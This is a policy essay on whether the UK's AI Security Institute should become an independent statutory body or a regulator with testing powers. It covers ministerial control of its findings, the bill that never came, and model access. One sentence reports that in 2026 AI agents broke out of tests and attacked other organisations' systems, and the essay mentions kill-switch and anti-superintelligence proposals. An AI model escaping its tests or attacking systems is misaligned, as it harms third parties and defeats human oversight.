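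Critics worry more about the minister's control of the facts than about the minister's attention. A minister who answers for the institute also decides what MPs can know about it, and usually wants to attract AI investment and avoid controversy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee believes that decisions about which risks society should accept belong to the government, "accountable to Parliament". That is a good argument for ministers making the decisions, but MPs can judge them only if they have the evidence. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's proposal, in which ministers would set the limits, the institute would supply technical evidence and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. Under the present design, the same minister could set the limits and withhold the evidence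 for or against them.

So far, nobody has publicly identified a finding that a minister buried, but this is weak reassurance because ministers control publication. The fairest test may be how a fact that ministers had reason to avoid came out. In May 2024 a Commons committee called on the next government to name developers who did not submit their models for testing, as Wired-Gov recorded. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, newspapers reported it first, and ministers avoided saying whether the institute had lost access more widely. The director confirmed the refusal in writing because a committee chair had asked him. Under the usual rules he would have needed ministers' agreement to write, so accountability to Parliament did work on that occasion, but only after MPs had learned from the press what to ask.

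## Should it become an independent statutory body?

An Act of Parliament could fix some of these weaknesses, and in late 2024 the government said it would pass one. Labour had won that summer's election with a manifesto promising binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful AI systems. Two years later there was no bill, and the institute was still a directorate.

### The bill that never came

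Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024 that a bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body with "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". He said the voluntary agreements on testing were "working, it's a good code", but the same bill would make them legally binding. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* reproduces part of the newspaper's report.

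Reports differed on the deadline. The Financial Times reported that MPs would see the bill in the current parliament, which can last until 2029, while Tech Monitor said the current session, a part of a parliament that usually lasts about a year. Parliament had started a new session by September 2026, so Kyle missed the earlier deadline, but the later one has not passed.

The plan was a modest law that would have required companies to keep their existing promises and made the institute that did the testing more independent. *Computing* reported that Kyle had assured technology firms that the law would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which everyone adds a favourite measure. In December he told MPs that the institute would move to arm's length from government, and that developers would face no stricter conditions on testing than they had already accepted (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety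 code won't be stricter when made law*).

The government also set out the plan in its written reply to a report by the Commons science committee. It agreed that Britain needed a law specific to AI and said it would "shortly" publish a consultation. It also said it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration" with developers (Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). That phrase suggests that even a statutory institute would have kept asking developers for models, with no power of its own to demand them.

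In a ministerial statement on 3 February 2025, the government still promised "highly targeted legislation" to strengthen the institute (Parallel Parliament's *Monday 3rd February 2025* (2025)). Eleven days later Kyle renamed the institute, and he opened his statement to MPs on the change with the government's plan to make Britain one of the world's biggest centres of AI innovation. In April the government began reviewing every arm's-length body, which made it an awkward time to create another. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted in September 2026 that the bill had not appeared and that Burnham's arrival had not changed this.

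Ministers do not seem to have announced that they had dropped the bill, so the reason is partly guesswork. Growth probably mattered more to them than a law that might annoy the companies whose investment they wanted. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had also warned that the bill would be complex to write. In October 2026, the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

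### New calls for a law in 2026

That summer, AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations' systems, which revived the subject. Narayan told Reuters in August that he would look at compulsory testing if it became the right way to protect the public, but did not want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism" (IT Pro's *Reports*).

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a new regulator. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee complained that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but no single body coordinates them. It also thought developers could too easily pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. It wanted Parliament to ban the most dangerous uses and regulate the others according to risk, with strong penalties. Woollacott's *Human rights committee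 calls for new AI safety law* (2026) described the proposed regulator as a body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain.

The committee's examples included sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and the use of facial recognition in public places. These have little to do with the institute's work on anthrax recipes and hacking tests, and Kyle had taken bias out of its remit in 2025. A regulator built for the committee's purposes would need many lawyers and experts on discrimination, so renaming the institute would not be enough.

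Parliamentarians also made narrower proposals that month. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a private member's bill, a type of bill that comes from outside the government and rarely becomes law. It would ban "artificial superintelligence", defined as AI able to do serious damage to national security by making human authorities ineffective. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a last-resort power to shut down AI systems in an emergency. The government rejected this, arguing that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue*). Officials said they were considering more targeted measures.

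In October Narayan went a little further, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" in a speech reported in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She pointed out that the government had promised only to "consider" stronger protections, "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and "look at" the reporting of near misses. Her criticism was accurate, though the cyber bill was already in the Lords, which gave Narayan a quick way to make small changes. He didn't mention any plan to change the institute's status, and neither did Burnham's announcement of 30 November, which named no AI bill.

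The most detailed proposal came from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a statutory regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training and tests, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

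### Independence and power

Kyle's bill would have loosened ministers' control of the institute and tightened the law on AI companies. These two changes are easy to confuse, but other parts of the British state show that either is possible without the other.

| | No power over companies | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Ministers have the last word** | The AI Security Institute | Screening of company takeovers for national security |
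| **Independent of ministers** | Office for Budget Responsibility | Competition and Markets Authority |

A public body's independence from ministers is separate from its legal power over companies. The Office for Budget Responsibility can embarrass a chancellor, but no company has to obey it. The officials who screen takeovers work in a ministry and a minister makes the decision, but a company that ignores that decision is breaking the law.

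Independence would protect findings that a minister wanted to suppress, but it would not have got the institute access to Mythos 5.1. Legal power would help when a company refuses access, but it would not stop a minister from suppressing findings. It could make suppression more likely, because a minister who could block a model would have more to offer a company in return for a data centre.

The select committees' proposals in 2026 were mainly about the institute's power, while Kyle's remark about the interests of British citizens was about its independence. Each case needs its own evidence. So far there is more evidence of companies refusing access, which supports the case for power, than of ministers hiding results, which would support the case for independence. That may be because outsiders can discover a refusal more easily.

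### Would legal powers cost the institute its access?

Defenders of the present arrangement argue that companies share models with the institute because it can't punish them. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told the New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". If his team could also issue fines, a company might still hand over its model as the law required but let its lawyers answer the questions, and its engineers would stop volunteering their concerns.

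Narayan gave some support for this in August, when he told Reuters that Britain's access to unreleased models was "really, really unique" and that only the United States also had it. By his account, the two governments that rely on voluntary agreements see models early, but the European Union does not, even though it has the strongest legal powers and its AI law's rules on testing and transparency had already taken effect.

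This evidence is weaker than it looks. Narayan was defending his own policy. The European Commission's enforcement powers had only just started, so they had had little time to drive anyone away. The EU's law also relies mainly on developers to assess their own models and wasn't designed to give officials an early look at every model.

His claim also creates a problem for the argument. Several other countries have set up similar institutes with no regulatory powers, and Australia has copied the voluntary approach. If companies mainly wanted testers who couldn't hurt them, those countries should also see unreleased models. Yet the British institute was the only one outside the United States to get Mythos Preview. Having no powers is therefore not enough to get access, and the other likely reasons for Britain's position are the institute's technical staff, its early start and Britain's close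 relations with Washington.

Voluntary access has also sometimes failed. A Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, contrary to what companies had agreed at Bletchley (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). At the time, the institute had no regulatory powers that could have deterred developers from giving access.

Countries that require testing or disclosure give a mixed picture:

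- **California.** Since January 2026 a state law has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI still agreed to voluntary testing by the federal government. So a duty to disclose in one office did not stop companies cooperating with another.
- **The European Union.** In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that helps companies comply with the EU's AI law. Meta refused. The previous year it had kept some new models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, though that quarrel was largely about data protection.
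- **China.** Developers have to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. Chinese companies comply because they can't launch otherwise, while the leading American chatbots are not officially available there, for reasons that go well beyond testing.

In each case, companies mostly obeyed a government that controlled something they needed, usually access to a large market. The usual downside was late or missing products, rather than companies refusing to be tested. But these cases don't show how candid the companies were, which is the central question in the British argument. A company can meet a legal duty to disclose and still tell the regulator as little as possible.

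Some company leaders now say they would accept a law. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published principles for legislation in November that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators. A law that also bound his rivals might suit him better than promises that only careful companies keep. His position is hard to reconcile with the claim that any compulsory testing would end cooperation. But Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5.1, so its support for a law in principle doesn't guarantee that it would provide a model when asked.

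If testing became compulsory, the institute would probably keep its access to models, but developers might well speak to it less frankly. That is a reason to keep the institute's researchers out of enforcement, but not to avoid enforcement altogether.

### Five options

The table compares the main choices. The times are rough estimates, and the effects of a statute would depend on how Parliament wrote it.

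| Option | Time to set up | Hiring | Access to models | Secrecy | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | Exceptions to civil service rules | By agreement | Ministers can withhold findings | A prime minister can move or close it |
| Published charter | Weeks or months | As now | By agreement | Ministers can withhold findings, but have to follow published rules | A later minister can drop it, but people would notice |
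| Executive agency | Up to a year | Mostly as now | By agreement | Chief executive publishes, but ministers can overrule | Ministers can close it, with central approval |
| Statutory research body | About two years | Could set its own pay | By agreement, unless the Act adds powers | Its board decides, within the Act | Only Parliament can abolish it |
| Regulator with testing powers | Two years or more | Could set its own pay, but would also need lawyers and inspectors | By law, where British law reaches | The Act decides what stays confidential | Only Parliament can abolish it |

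Ministers have in practice left the institute as it is. In May 2026 a minister told Parliament that it was one of the only labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models (Westminster Brief). The best argument for making no change is that the institute already works, and that several generations of models would appear before a bill could pass. The best objection is that it works only while the prime minister is interested and companies are willing to cooperate, and companies were not always willing even in its first year.

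A published charter would be a short agreement between the minister and the institute. It could require the institute to list the models it had tested and to publish each evaluation within a fixed time after a model's release. Under it, a minister who blocked a report on grounds of national security would have to tell a committee chair in confidence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits on AI and on what evidence. A charter could make much of that evidence public. Nobody prominent seems to be campaigning for one. A minister could ignore the charter, but that would break a public promise, and no such promise exists today.

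Kyle could have created **an executive agency** without waiting for his bill, because an agency doesn't need an Act. He tied the change to legislation, which suggests that he wanted a statutory body or wasn't in a hurry. An agency would give MPs separate accounts and a chief executive to question, but the institute would still need exceptions to hire many of its researchers. The strongest objection is that getting approval would take a lot of work for a small gain in independence, since the minister could still give the agency orders. The option also has no obvious supporter.

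**A statutory research body** is the fuller version of Kyle's plan. It would help most with pay, because an Act could free the institute from civil service pay scales, as ARIA's did. Staff could still see classified information, since people outside ministries can hold security clearance. An Act might not make the institute more open, because ministers could ask for a body that handles intelligence to be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, as ARIA is.

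The best objection to independence is that it would put the institute further from the ministers who have been most useful to it, for instance in the talks before the White House reportedly dropped its request in October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). GOV.UK lists the Prime Minister's Office, not the institute, as the publisher of the November letter. A supporter of independence could cite this as proof that the institute doesn't have its own voice, and an opponent could reply that hardly anyone would have read the letter otherwise. An independent chair could write to the prime minister, but so can the chairs of many other public bodies.

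**A regulator with testing powers** has the most support in Parliament, though its supporters want different things from it. In November 2023, the month the institute was launched, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced a private member's bill on AI (IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*). The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill proposed an "AI Authority" to make sure existing regulators took account of AI and handled it consistently (AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024*). The Commons business committee wants something much stronger, and the Ada Lovelace Institute has called for a power to approve models before release.

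Parliament could put the institute inside the regulator or leave it outside. If it were inside, an engineer who found a hole in a model's safeguards might also be collecting evidence for a fine, which would make companies guarded. It might also put off researchers who joined to do science. The business committee therefore wants to keep the two separate, but then someone must decide what the institute may tell the regulator. Companies will treat the institute as the regulator's informant if it passes on everything, but if it passes on nothing, the regulator will have to build a second team of rare and expensive experts.

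The Air Accidents Investigation Branch may offer a model that would let the institute stay in its ministry. The branch is part of the Department for Transport, not a separate legal body, and is independent of the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates airlines. Its inspectors have a legal right to evidence after a crash. They investigate to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and the law restricts the release of sensitive material such as cockpit recordings. The branch publishes its findings, and the regulator decides what to do about them. Parliament could similarly give the institute a right to test models and a duty to publish its main findings, and restrict what it passed on about a company's private research. The comparison is imperfect because the branch investigates after an accident, while the institute mainly aims to find faults before they cause harm.

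Private testers could take on some of the routine work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could help set standards for testing firms in sensitive areas, and that the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing and certification bodies, could certify the firms that meet them. They were writing about building an industry rather than a regulator, but a regulator could send developers to those firms and leave the institute to study new dangers. They also warn against stretching the institute's technical staff too thin.

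The best objection to a regulator is that most of the companies are abroad. The business committee itself acknowledged that firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Britain could stop a company selling a model to British customers, but that would hurt those customers first, and the model would still be available elsewhere. It couldn't inspect a training run in California. The law would probably affect Google DeepMind most, because its headquarters are in London. The committee proposes passing the law at home while negotiating an international convention. It wants ministers to publish their aims for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency within three months, and says that seeking an international agreement must not delay protections at home.

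On this evidence, making the institute a statutory research body is the weaker half of Kyle's proposal. If Parliament wants power over AI companies, a separate regulator is a better place for it. A charter could partly address the problem of ministerial control within a few weeks.

An Act would matter much more under a prime minister who wanted to silence or close the institute, but that prime minister would not pass one. ARIA's Act took a year to get through Parliament even with government support. If Parliament wants the protection, it will have to legislate while the government is still friendly, even though ministers see the least need for it then.
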